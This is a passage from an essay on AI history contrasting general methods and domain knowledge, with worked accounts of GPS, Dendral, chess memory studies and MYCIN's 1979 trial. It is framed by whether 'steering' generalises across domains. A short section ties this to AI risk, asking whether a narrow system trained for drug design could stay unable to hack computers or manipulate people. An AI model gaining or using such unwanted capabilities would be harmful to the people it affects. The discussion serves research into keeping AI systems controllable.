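# General methods and domain knowledge in the history of AI, and what they show about skill at steering outcomes

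## The three periods and the question they raise

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed about what makes a program good at solving problems. Some have looked for general methods, which work in many fields without being redesigned for each one. Others have focused on domain knowledge, meaning the facts, rules and patterns that help in one field, such as which symptoms go with which infection. Histories of AI often divide this disagreement into three periods. General methods lead in the first, domain knowledge leads in the second, and general methods return in the third in the form of learning.

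The first period starts around 1957 with the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed to keep its problem-solving procedure separate from the details of any one problem. They described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS used heuristic search, which means exploring possible states using rules of thumb about which steps look promising. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) recalled that by 1965 it had become clear that the main AI programs all relied on this technique.

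The second period, from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, is that of expert systems. An expert system has a reusable inference engine, which draws conclusions from rules that programmers elicit from experts in one field. Much of this work grew out of a project that Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, launched at Stanford, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM. One of the project's programs, Dendral, guessed the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and another, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Richard Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, wrote that the need for a large amount of knowledge in any realistic domain had become "almost an axiom" of the field, before proposing a partial way around it. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, called the same idea the knowledge principle: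 a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well. The commercial market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards.

Neural networks dominate the third period. These are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data or from the system's own experience. They returned to the centre of AI in the 2010s, though the basic ideas were already decades old. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, attributed their late success to more computing power, deeper networks and more data. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the best-known lesson from this history, that general methods which exploit growing computation outperform methods built on human knowledge in the long run. It is disputed whether the field really swung back and forth in this way, and Newell already doubted in 1982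 that the turn to knowledge was a paradigm change.

### Search, and why it needs knowledge

A Rubik's Cube can illustrate what the early programs did. A *state* is one arrangement of the coloured pieces. An *operator* is an action that turns one state into another, here a twist of one part of the cube. The *goal* is the state in which every side shows a single colour. Each possible twist of the scrambled cube leads to a new state, each new state leads to others, and together they form the *search tree*. Solving the cube means finding a path through the tree to the goal.

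The tree quickly becomes too large to search. Suppose a problem offers 10 choices at every step and takes 10 steps to solve. There are then 10¹⁰, or ten billion, paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second gets through them in a little under three hours. If the problem takes 20 steps, the same computer needs about three million years. Researchers call this growth *combinatorial explosion*. Faster hardware helps only a little, because a machine ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Cutting the number of choices helps far more. Someone who knows enough about the 10-step problem to rule out eight of the ten choices at each step has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths left to check.

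A real Rubik's Cube is harder to search than the simplified calculation suggests. Korf put the number of its states at about 4 × 10¹⁹ and estimated that blind search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average.

Heuristic search and related methods try to prune the search tree without much knowledge of the problem. Korf defined a *weak method* as a general problem-solving strategy for use when there is too little knowledge to support a more powerful technique, and he counted four. Generate-and-test proposes candidate solutions and checks each one. Hill climbing takes whichever step improves a score. Heuristic search also uses a score, but tolerates one that sometimes misleads. Means-ends analysis, the central method of GPS, compares the present state with the goal and picks an operator that reduces the difference. These methods are called weak because they assume little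 about the problem, so they apply almost anywhere but guarantee little. Laird and Newell, in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

These methods can fail when they lack the little information they need, as Korf found with a smaller Rubik's Cube, two pieces to a side. This cube has only 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to visit every one and record its true distance from the goal. The average distance was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. Korf then tried four plausible ways to score a state's closeness to the goal, such as counting the pieces already in their correct position and orientation. None of the scores correlated positively with actual closeness. For almost every value of every score, the states with that value were on average within 10% of 8.76 moves from the goal, and the states that looked most nearly solved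 were further away than average. Means-ends analysis did no better, because it works through a list of subgoals and assumes that it never has to undo a finished one, but solving a Rubik's Cube requires doing so constantly.

People do solve the cube. They learn sequences of twists that disturb the finished part, restore it, and leave one more piece in place. Korf wrote a program that found such sequences by searching outward from the solved state. Finding the whole set took about as much time as solving a single scrambled cube without them, and the program could then solve any starting position quickly. The sequences are domain knowledge, useless for chess or medicine, but they came from a general procedure rather than an expert. A system can therefore have both a general method and domain knowledge, though the usual account of the three periods rather encourages people to treat them as rivals.

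### Is steering one skill or many?

Solving a cube is a small example of *steering*, which means choosing actions to bring the world into a state the agent is aiming for. Winning a lawsuit, curing a patient and getting a bill through parliament are also examples. The history of AI might help to show whether steering is one skill that carries across domains or a collection of separate skills.

The term "steering" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who describe intelligence as a combination of prediction and steering in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. An article in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this definition fuses understanding with acting. It argues that an economist can understand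 markets without directing them, and that steering also takes feedback, memory, a means of acting and goals that persist. This is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for the question about steering, which concerns only systems that act towards some end. It does imply that broad knowledge shown in an examination is poor evidence of broad steering, which has to be judged by what the system brings about.

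If steering is one skill, training a system to be much better at bringing about outcomes in one domain should also improve it in domains where it had no training, at least once it has the relevant facts. If steering is many skills, the improvement should be limited to the trained domain. It may well be that some components, such as breaking a goal into parts or noticing that a plan has failed, carry over widely and others hardly at all. In that case, the useful question is how much carries over, and between which domains.

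Much of the argument about AI risk depends on whether skills in different domains are separate or rest on a common skill. Suppose a company wants a system that is superb at designing drugs but cannot break into computers or manipulate people. If these skills are separate, the company can leave the dangerous ones out of the training. If they rest on a common skill, a system trained to be very capable in one domain may be hard to keep incapable in the others. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre distinguishes narrow-purpose from general-purpose AI and argues that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and should build other things instead. Any such plan needs an estimate of how strong a narrow system can become before it stops being narrow.

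MIRI's *The Problem* describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to navigating social situations. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills in different domains". An uneven record is therefore not good evidence that skills are separate, since people who expect generality later also predict an uneven record for now. Measuring how much skill in one domain carries over to others would help distinguish the two views.

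### Three questions that the usual story merges

"General" can describe at least two different things, and the familiar account of the three periods slides between them while also mixing in a dispute about knowledge. It helps to ask separately:

1. How widely does the *method* apply? A method here may be a search procedure, an inference engine or a training algorithm.
2. Where does the *knowledge* come from? People may write it in, or the system may learn it.
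3. How wide is the *competence* of the finished system, the one that someone actually switches on and uses?

The table compares four systems on these counts. The Go program learns by playing against itself. The large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing and is then usually trained further to make it useful.

| System | How widely the method applies | Where the knowledge comes from | How wide the finished system's competence is |
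|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Any problem that a person can restate as states, operators and a goal | People, who write it in afresh for each problem | Puzzles and small formal problems, one at a time |
| MYCIN | The inference engine also runs on rules from other fields | Rules that programmers elicit from physicians | Blood infections |
| Go program | The training algorithm also works for chess and other games | The system's own games, starting from the rules | Go |
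| Large language model | The training algorithm works on text, program code and other sequences | Learning, mostly from what people have written | Many fields, at uneven levels |

MYCIN's method was reusable, although most histories treat the system as an example of the narrow, knowledge-heavy approach. The Communications of the ACM column recounts that its builders removed the medical rules and kept the rest as a shell called Emycin, which other people could load with rules from other domains. MYCIN's medical competence did not carry over to those domains.

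The Go program is the case that most often causes confusion. Nobody writes Go strategy into it, and its algorithm masters chess just as well, so it is a success for general methods in Sutton's sense. But each trained system plays only the game it trained on. Geffner drew a related distinction between learners, which derive their behaviour from experience, and planners, which work out a solution directly from a description of the problem. A planner can compute a rule of thumb for guiding search on any problem that fits its format. A learner can acquire a very good one for a single problem, but it makes no progress on a new problem unless it has had experience of related ones. Someone who concludes that steering is a general skill because general learning algorithms beat hand-coded knowledge has moved from the first question to the third without an argument. The reverse inference also fails,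 because a system's design, training or capacity can be devoted to a narrow range of tasks without anyone writing knowledge in by hand, as with the Go program.

Only the language model is a single trained system with wide competence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) mentions legal briefs, advanced mathematics and medical diagnosis as things that AI systems now do. But a model trained on law, mathematics and medicine might be competent in all three either because it learned something common to them or because it learned each subject separately. Its knowledge is also hard to classify, because the system learned it, but mostly from what people had already written for one another.

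### What kinds of evidence there are

Programmers' reports on their own systems are the oldest kind of evidence. A working program proves that something is possible, which matters in a field where people often deny it. But it is little evidence of reliability, because the builder chooses the examples. The standard cautionary example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for his 1971 thesis, which conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table. Its published dialogue impressed a generation of students. According to the Communications of the ACM column, Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program was never robust, even within its tiny world.

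Field trials correct for this by testing a system on cases its builders did not choose, ideally with independent judges and human experts for comparison. They can show that a system is good enough to use in its own field, but not whether it would work in another. Contests in chess, Go or speech recognition add a common measure of performance and competitors trying to win. But the winner usually differs from the loser in several ways, such as hardware, data and engineering effort, so the result alone does not show which difference mattered.

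Historical records show what researchers believed, built and abandoned, and when. They can refute a tidy account of the past, but they cannot show what would have happened if one thing had been different. The people who left them were also often parties to the dispute. Newell, for example, said at the start of his own history that he was a partisan in parts of it.

Theorems hold wherever their assumptions do, so they can completely rule out some claims about universal methods, but whether the world satisfies those assumptions is an empirical question. Comparisons of trained models come closest to a direct test, because an experimenter can keep the algorithm fixed, change what the system trains on, and measure how performance changes in a field left out of the training. It is hard to verify that the field really was left out when a model was trained on a large part of the internet.

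## The General Problem Solver and the tests of its generality

GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. In 1956 it produced its first proof of a theorem in symbolic logic. Laird and Rosenbloom, two of Newell's collaborators, note in their survey of his career, *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), that all of the program's methods and knowledge were specific to that subject. Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted one system that could solve problems in many subjects, rather than a new program for each.

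Newell and Simon asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and in the summer of 1957 they found the central idea of GPS, a method they called means-ends analysis, in the record of one student's session. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, described it as a key mechanism in human problem solving. GPS was therefore meant both as a general problem solver and as a theory of how people think. Its builders wanted it to proceed as the students did and did not try to make it as strong as possible, so a slow or clumsy performance by GPS is only limited evidence against general methods.

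### Means-ends analysis, step by step

Like a program for the Rubik's Cube, GPS needs a description of the states, the operators and the goal. It also needs a list of the ways two states can differ, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a *table of connections*, which links each difference to the operators that reduce it. GPS then repeats four steps.

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the differences.
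2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces it.
4. If the rules allow that operator now, apply it and go back to step 1. If they do not, set a subgoal of reaching a state in which they do, and start from step 1 on the subgoal.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and a flight reduces it. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals. GPS handles each subgoal the same way as the original problem.

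Subgoals can lead to further subgoals without end. To limit this, GPS drops a subgoal unless the difference it targets is easier to remove than the one GPS is already working on.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how much the method depends on what people supply. The puzzle has three pegs and, in its small version, three disks of different sizes. The disks start on the left peg with the largest at the bottom, and the aim is to get them all to the right peg. A move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Someone who wants GPS to solve the puzzle can define three differences, one for each disk that could be on the wrong peg. The table of connections links each difference to moving that disk, and the ranking puts the large disk first. The solution then begins as follows.

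1. All three disks are on the wrong peg. The large one ranks first, so GPS picks the move that takes it to the right peg. Two disks lie on top of it, so GPS sets a subgoal of making the move legal, which means getting both smaller disks onto the middle peg.
2. Compared with this subgoal, the medium and small disks are on the wrong peg. The medium disk ranks higher, so GPS picks the move that takes it to the middle. The small disk lies on top of it, and the only place where the small disk is out of the way is the right peg.
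3. Moving the small disk to the right peg is legal, so GPS does it. It can then move the medium disk to the middle peg.
4. The small disk still has to join the medium one, so GPS moves it to the middle peg. The large disk is now free, and GPS moves it to the right peg, where it stays.

Three more moves finish the puzzle. The total is seven, the fewest possible, and GPS never takes a wrong turn.

Now suppose the person had ranked the small disk first. GPS would move it to the right peg at once. The medium disk could then reach that peg only if the small one left it, but GPS would reject the subgoal of moving the small disk off, because that would bring back a difference ranked above the one it is working on. The same procedure fails because the ranking is wrong.

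With three disks the puzzle has only 27 arrangements, but with twenty it has about 3.5 billion, and the shortest solution takes more than a million moves. If the ranking runs from the largest disk to the smallest, means-ends analysis still never has to backtrack. That one line of information about the domain eliminates all the unnecessary search. But whoever writes it has already noticed the most important fact about the puzzle, that small disks never need to stay put while a larger one is out of place.

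### What had to change from one subject to the next

GPS's builders first applied it to symbolic logic and trigonometry. In both, the task is to turn one expression into another by a series of permitted rewritings. The table shows what the builders had to supply for each, with the Tower of Hanoi for comparison.

| | Symbolic logic | Trigonometry | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Twelve rules of inference | Algebraic simplification, factoring and trigonometric identities | Moving one disk |
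| Differences | Six kinds, such as a missing variable or symbols in the wrong order | Four of the same six | Which disk is on the wrong peg |
| Ranking | Missing or surplus variables first, order of symbols last | Almost the same, with one kind of difference moved up | Largest disk first |
| How GPS finds a relevant operator | A table of connections | Mostly a test that compares the expression with what each operator would produce | A table of connections |

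The General Problem Solver used the same four-step procedure and most of the same differences for logic and trigonometry, but it needed new operators and a new way of finding a relevant one. This is real transfer, but between similar subjects, since both consist of rewriting strings of symbols by fixed rules. The Tower of Hanoi shares none of these differences, and only the procedure carries over.

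The problems were also small. In one published example, GPS used 16 goals and subgoals to turn one logical expression into another. In another, it used 33 to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. A person with a little training can do either on paper in a few minutes.

GPS's builders pointed out that a program could work out much of the table of connections for logic by comparing the two sides of each rule and noting what had changed. Simon adds that they also found schemes by which GPS could learn which operators reduced which differences, and could even build its own operators from a small set of simpler ones. Writing the table by hand was therefore at least sometimes a convenience rather than a necessity, though someone still had to describe the problem.

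GPS had a second general method, which its builders called planning. It dropped some of the details of a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as an outline for the full one. In logic, for example, it ignored the order of the symbols and the words such as "and" and "or" that connected them. A problem with 10 choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ paths, but an outline that divides it into four parts of five steps can leave only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000, to check. That is the best case, because some outlines cannot be filled in, including the first one that GPS tried in a published logic problem. Laird and Rosenbloom credit this version of GPS as the first planning program to use several levels of abstraction. They add that neither it nor a similar later program matched the way people switch between outline and detail.

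### Ernst and Newell's eleven tasks

George Ernst, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked with Newell to test GPS's generality more thoroughly. They described the work in *Generality and GPS* and then in a book, *GPS* (1969), which revised Ernst's 1966 thesis. They aimed to widen the range of problems GPS could accept while holding its power fixed. This was a sensible design, because when a program becomes both broader and stronger, it is hard to tell whether the two changes are related.

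Ernst and Newell gave GPS eleven kinds of task. Several were puzzles about moving things under restrictions:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank
- getting a father and his two sons across a river in a boat that cannot carry all of them
- measuring out a quantity of water with jugs of the wrong sizes
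- making three coins show the same face in exactly three moves
- helping a monkey to reach some bananas by moving a box

The others were solving simple problems in integral calculus, proving theorems in a richer form of logic, working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, continuing a series of letters, and finding a walk that crosses each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, so GPS's search was bound to fail. GPS solved examples of the other ten.

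GPS had an impressive range for a program of the 1960s. The same procedure worked on a calculus problem and a river crossing, which have little in common on the surface. The problems were tiny, however. The missionaries and cannibals can reach only 16 positions without breaking the rules, and three coins have only eight combinations of heads and tails. Searching every position in a fixed order would solve these puzzles too. Solving them shows that GPS could accept many kinds of problem, but it hardly tests whether means-ends analysis is a good way to solve those problems.

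Small puzzles had a purpose. Newell later wrote that the monkey-and-bananas task, based on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with a chimpanzee called Sultan, would have seemed insignificant in the field's early years. It became useful in the mid-1960s because researchers no longer needed to show that a machine could do something difficult and now wanted to understand everyday reasoning.

Much of Ernst and Newell's difficulty was with representation, the form in which the program receives a problem. In logic, for example, the goal is a particular expression, and GPS can compare the current expression with it. In calculus, the goal is any expression that no longer contains an integral sign, so the program has to accept a description of the goal instead of the goal itself. The form has to be flexible enough to express many problems, but regular enough for the program to find differences and match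 them with operators. Each new kind of problem made one requirement or the other harder to meet.

People chose the representation, and their choice can remove much of a problem's difficulty. Laird and Rosenbloom discuss the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver learns at the start that D is 5. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column adds L to itself plus the carried 1, so R must be odd. In the leftmost column, R is at least 5 + G, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9. A program that represents only which digit each letter has cannot record these limits on R until it has guessed L and G. Once someone adds carries and odd or even numbers to the representation, the puzzle becomes much easier, although its rules are the same.

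John McCarthy (1976), a founder of AI and the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, made a similar observation in *Finite State Search Problems* about a class of search problems to which he thought many others could be reduced. He expected that reducing a problem to the standard form would often be harder than solving it afterwards. If he was right, Ernst and Newell tested GPS on the easier part of problem solving, because they put the problems into GPS's form themselves. Newell later worked on this missing part in Soar, the successor to GPS that he built with Laird and Rosenbloom.

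### Newell's trade-off between power and generality

In a 1969 essay on ill-structured problems, Newell proposed a reason why general methods tend to be weak. A method works only on problems that meet certain conditions. Its *generality* depends on how many problems meet them, and its *power* depends on how likely it is to find a solution, how good the solution is, and how much time and memory it uses. Each condition provides information that the method can use to solve the problem. Removing a condition makes the method apply to more problems but leaves it with less information, so its power falls.

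Generate-and-test is near one end of this scale because it requires almost nothing. Hill climbing requires only a score. The simplex method is near the other end. It solves linear programming problems, such as planning the most profitable mix of products to make from limited materials. Both the profit and the limits must be simple sums of the quantities produced. Only a small minority of problems meet this condition, but for those that do, the method finds the best possible answer or shows that there is none.

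The trade-off between generality and power applies only to the best available methods. A bad method can be both narrow and weak, so it can become more general without losing power. Ernst and Newell's experiment makes sense only if GPS had room for this kind of improvement, and the eleven tasks suggest that it had some.

The trade-off also applies to a single method, but a system can contain many. A system with a thousand strong methods and a good way of choosing among them would be both general and powerful. So would a system that started with a weak method and used it to discover strong ones, as Korf's program did when it found sequences of twists for the Rubik's Cube. Newell's argument therefore does not rule out a system that is good at steering in many domains, but it does imply that such a system must get information about each domain from somewhere.

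### The Lighthill report and the replies to it

The best-known attack on general methods came from James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field who was famous for his work on fluid dynamics. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a survey of AI from him and published it in 1973. Lighthill thought that AI had disappointed its supporters, and he gave combinatorial explosion as a general cause. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster, so a method that works on a toy problem fails on a realistic one. He argued that some programs did perform well because programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject. British support for AI research shrank after the report.

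McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and the record supports him. Newell's 1955 design for a chess program relied on rules of thumb because, as Laird and Rosenbloom explain, nothing else would cut the enormous number of possibilities down to a manageable size. But Lighthill's main claim was that the general methods did not scale, and recognising the problem did not solve it. GPS's eleven tasks don't answer that claim either, because none of them was large enough for an explosion to matter.

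McCarthy also objected that Lighthill's division of AI into practical automation, the study of the brain, and robot-building as a bridge between the two left no place for studying problem solving in its own right, which McCarthy considered the field's main scientific task. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose comments the council printed alongside the report, argued that AI was valuable chiefly for what it could contribute to the study of human thought. Both men used these arguments to defend the research, perhaps rightly, but not the power of its methods.

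The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks has billions of arrangements, but a single line about the order of the disks removes the combinatorial explosion. None of the obvious scores or orderings does this for the Rubik's Cube. How soon a general method fails therefore depends on the structure of the domain and on how easily a person or program can discover that structure. Lighthill was right that search without such information fails quickly, but this doesn't mean that the information has to be plentiful or that a person has to supply it.

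### How much of GPS was general

The procedure at the centre of GPS did prove to be general. It worked across the puzzles and formal subjects that its builders tried, and other people used it elsewhere. Laird and Rosenbloom call it a staple of AI planning systems and give the 1971 program STRIPS as the classic example. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) wrote that Newell and Simon's analysis of means-ends problem solving could serve as a general characterization of the structure of human cognition. He added that it could not by itself explain why people vary in how they solve problems or why they improve with practice, which he explained with a theory built on rules that people acquire and strengthen. A solver can therefore carry the habit of comparing the situation with the goal and turning obstacles into subgoals from one domain to another, but what it achieves in any particular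 domain depends heavily on knowing which differences matter there and which actions remove them.

The eleven tasks don't show whether the same core would be enough to win lawsuits, find cures or pass legislation. In all of them, the rules were fixed and complete, nobody opposed the solver, and actions had exactly the effects described, none of which is true of most attempts to steer events in the world.

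Some of GPS's apparent limits may also have come from the computers of the time rather than from the method. Newell recalled that his group had to abandon its favourite version of the programming language it was developing because the machines had only about 4,000 words of memory. But faster machines alone would not have overcome the combinatorial explosion in blind search.

Newell and Simon had their own reasons to be dissatisfied with GPS. Simon recalled that the program tended to keep setting subgoals beneath subgoals, with no way for its upper levels to regain control. The two also noticed that people working on puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT often chose their next step without comparing the situation with the goal. These people seemed to know many separate things of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Newell and Simon began to write such knowledge as independent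 if-then rules, each of which applies whenever its condition holds. Feigenbaum and his colleague Bruce Buchanan heard Newell lecture on these rules at Stanford in 1967 and adopted them to store chemists' knowledge in Dendral.

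## Expert systems and the field trials of hand-coded knowledge

Dendral began as Feigenbaum's attempt to study how scientists form hypotheses, not as an attempt to store expertise. He wanted a more realistic problem than puzzles and games, and in 1965 Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Stanford, suggested working out the structure of molecules. According to *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by members of the project (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), NASA planned to look for life on Mars with a mass spectrometer, and Lederberg wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued.

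### From fifteen million molecules to one

A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and records the number of fragments of each mass. The chemist must then work out how the atoms were joined, but the same atoms can usually fit together in many ways. Twenty carbon atoms, forty-three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom can form 14,715,813 different structures.

Dendral tackles this in three stages.

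1. *Plan.* Rules for reading the spectrum infer some of the pieces that the molecule must contain.
2. *Generate.* A procedure lists every chemically plausible structure that contains those pieces, without repeating any.
3. *Test.* A third part of the program predicts the spectrum that each candidate would produce and ranks the candidates by how well the prediction fits.

Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg described in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) how the program came to need the first stage. The generator and the test were general, at least within chemistry, because they could handle any molecule without rings. With only a crude theory of fragmentation, they did well on some small molecules. For the amino acid threonine, which has 1,758 possible structures, Dendral generated two and ranked the right one first. On larger molecules the generator produced too many candidates, and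 the test was too slow to run on them all. The team tried using the full theory of fragmentation to reject structures while they were only partly built. That also failed, partly because the theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule and the generator built from the centre outwards.

Chemists' rules for reading spectra worked much better. One rule detects ketones, which are molecules with a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28 somewhere along a carbon chain. A ketone tends to break on one side of this group or the other, so the group can stay attached to either part of the chain. Butanone, a common solvent, has a mass of 72, with a piece of mass 15 on one side of the group and a piece of mass 29 on the other. The two breaks give fragments of 15 + 28 = 43 and 29 + 28 = 57. These add up to 100, which is 28 more than the whole molecule, because both fragments include the group. The rule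 looks for two peaks whose masses add up to 28 more than the molecule's, and then checks for peaks at the masses of the side pieces, which are 15 and 29 for butanone.

Once Dendral has found the group and the masses on either side of it, the generator has far fewer structures to consider. For each of three ketones with nine carbon atoms, it produced between four and seven candidates out of 1,936, and the program's testing stage ranked the correct one first. However, Dendral's builders ran this trial themselves, and it was not entirely clean, because they had changed the rules since an earlier version wrongly excluded the correct structure for two of the three ketones.

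The most striking result came from amines, which contain nitrogen. For the compound with 14,715,813 possible structures, Dendral used rules about the mass spectrum to reduce the number to 1,284,792, and adding a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum left only one. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialized methods solved amine problems up to thirty thousand times faster than the program's most general ones.

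Experts' knowledge accounts for only part of this. The NMR spectrum is extra evidence, which shows among other things how many groups of one carbon and three hydrogens the molecule contains. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that a human expert who had only the mass spectrum would be no better off than the program. The team obtained the ketone rules through long sessions with chemists, but another program, the Planning Rule Generator, derived the amine rules from the general theory of how molecules break up. People wrote the theory and decided which part of it to use, but they did not have to write each rule.

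The 1971 paper considered what this meant for general problem solving. One view at the time, the "big switch" hypothesis, was that a general problem solver is a collection of specialists and a switch that selects the right one. Its supporters pointed out that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, but this was an everyday observation, and nobody had measured the transfer. Dendral had such a switch, with one setting for each family of molecules it had rules for and a default setting that used the general procedures when there was no specialist. The program had to rely on the default in most of chemistry, where, by its builders' own account, it performed like a novice or worse.

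### The knowledge principle

Dendral's builders drew a broader lesson from the program, which became the knowledge principle. Lenat and Feigenbaum stressed that the knowledge must be mostly specific to the domain. They argued for the principle roughly as follows.

1. A hard problem has an immense number of possible solutions, and intelligence is the ability to find an adequate one quickly.
2. Knowledge can take the place of search. A search may be expensive to carry out, but its result is cheap to keep.
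3. Only a small part of this knowledge can be made general enough to apply in other domains without losing most of its power.
4. High competence in a domain therefore depends mainly on knowledge of that domain.

They also proposed a rough curve for the value of added knowledge. Each piece is worth more than the last until the system reaches ordinary professional competence, and after that new pieces mostly deal with rare cases. For many useful tasks, they thought, between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules would be enough for competence, and about as many again would bring the system close to the best experts. They saw no need for a sophisticated new way of reasoning, since the expert systems of the time worked with very simple ones.

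The second step is persuasive, and Korf's Rubik's Cube program illustrates it well. But that program found its knowledge without an expert, so the principle specifies what a competent system must contain but not how the system acquires it.

The third step matters most for the question about steering, and it has the weakest support. Lenat and Feigenbaum's main evidence for the principle was that thousands of expert systems were at work in fields from geology to financial services, and that these systems had little in common except that each contained rules of thumb about a technical problem. This is good evidence that specific knowledge is useful. But the builders had looked for narrow tasks with recognized experts, where a few hundred rules might be enough, and no one had measured how much of a system's contents would have helped in another field. Lindsay and colleagues were more cautious,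 writing that Dendral's success at a time when general systems were failing did not settle which approach was better.

### What chess masters remember

Psychology seemed to support the knowledge principle. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that grandmasters did not search much further ahead than good amateurs. Grandmasters may have played better because they knew more.

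William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. With about 24 pieces on the board, the master placed roughly 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the same number of pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players placed only a few correctly.

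The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognized familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns. On this account, chess skill consists largely of knowledge that is useless outside chess. Feigenbaum was making a similar claim about chemists.

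The original experiment had only three players, but its main result has held up well. Later studies with more people found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards, as one would expect if a few familiar patterns appear by chance. The result's implications for skill are less clear, because remembering a position is different from choosing a move, and some of the memory may be a by-product of years of play. A chess master might also have a transferable ability, such as checking a plan for flaws, that a five-second memory test could not detect.

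### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN was a purer test of the knowledge view than Dendral, because it had no large space of structures to search. Edward Shortliffe, who was training as a physician at Stanford, built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, described a program with 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. In ordinary English, one of them reads:

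> If the organism has a gram-negative stain, is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.

A Gram stain is a laboratory dye that separates bacteria into two broad classes. MYCIN applies the rule by *backward chaining*, starting from the question and working back to the facts that would answer it.

1. To recommend a drug, the program looks for rules whose conclusions recommend drugs. One of them lists five that work against Bacteroides.
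2. That rule requires the identity of the organism, so finding the identity becomes a subgoal.
3. The program looks for rules that draw conclusions about identity and finds the one above, along with others.
4. That rule requires the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen. These are laboratory findings, so MYCIN asks the physician for them.

Like GPS, MYCIN turns whatever is missing into a subgoal. But because its evidence is uncertain, MYCIN tries every relevant rule and combines the results, rather than stopping at the first rule that applies.

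The 0.6 in the rule is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, both positive, the combined factor is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

Suppose a second rule supports Bacteroides with a factor of 0.5. The first rule's factor of 0.6 is 0.4 short of certainty. The second rule closes half of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1.

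The formula let physicians add rules one at a time without working out how each one interacted with all the others. But it treated the rules as separate evidence, so if two rules relied on much the same symptom, MYCIN in effect counted the symptom twice.

### The blinded trial of 1979

MYCIN's builders had already compared it with specialists on blood infections. The results were hard to interpret because the specialists knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a more careful trial on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

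A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. These eight people had the same written summary as MYCIN, could consult textbooks and had no time limit. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that any came from a computer.

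| Who prescribed | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the prescription missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
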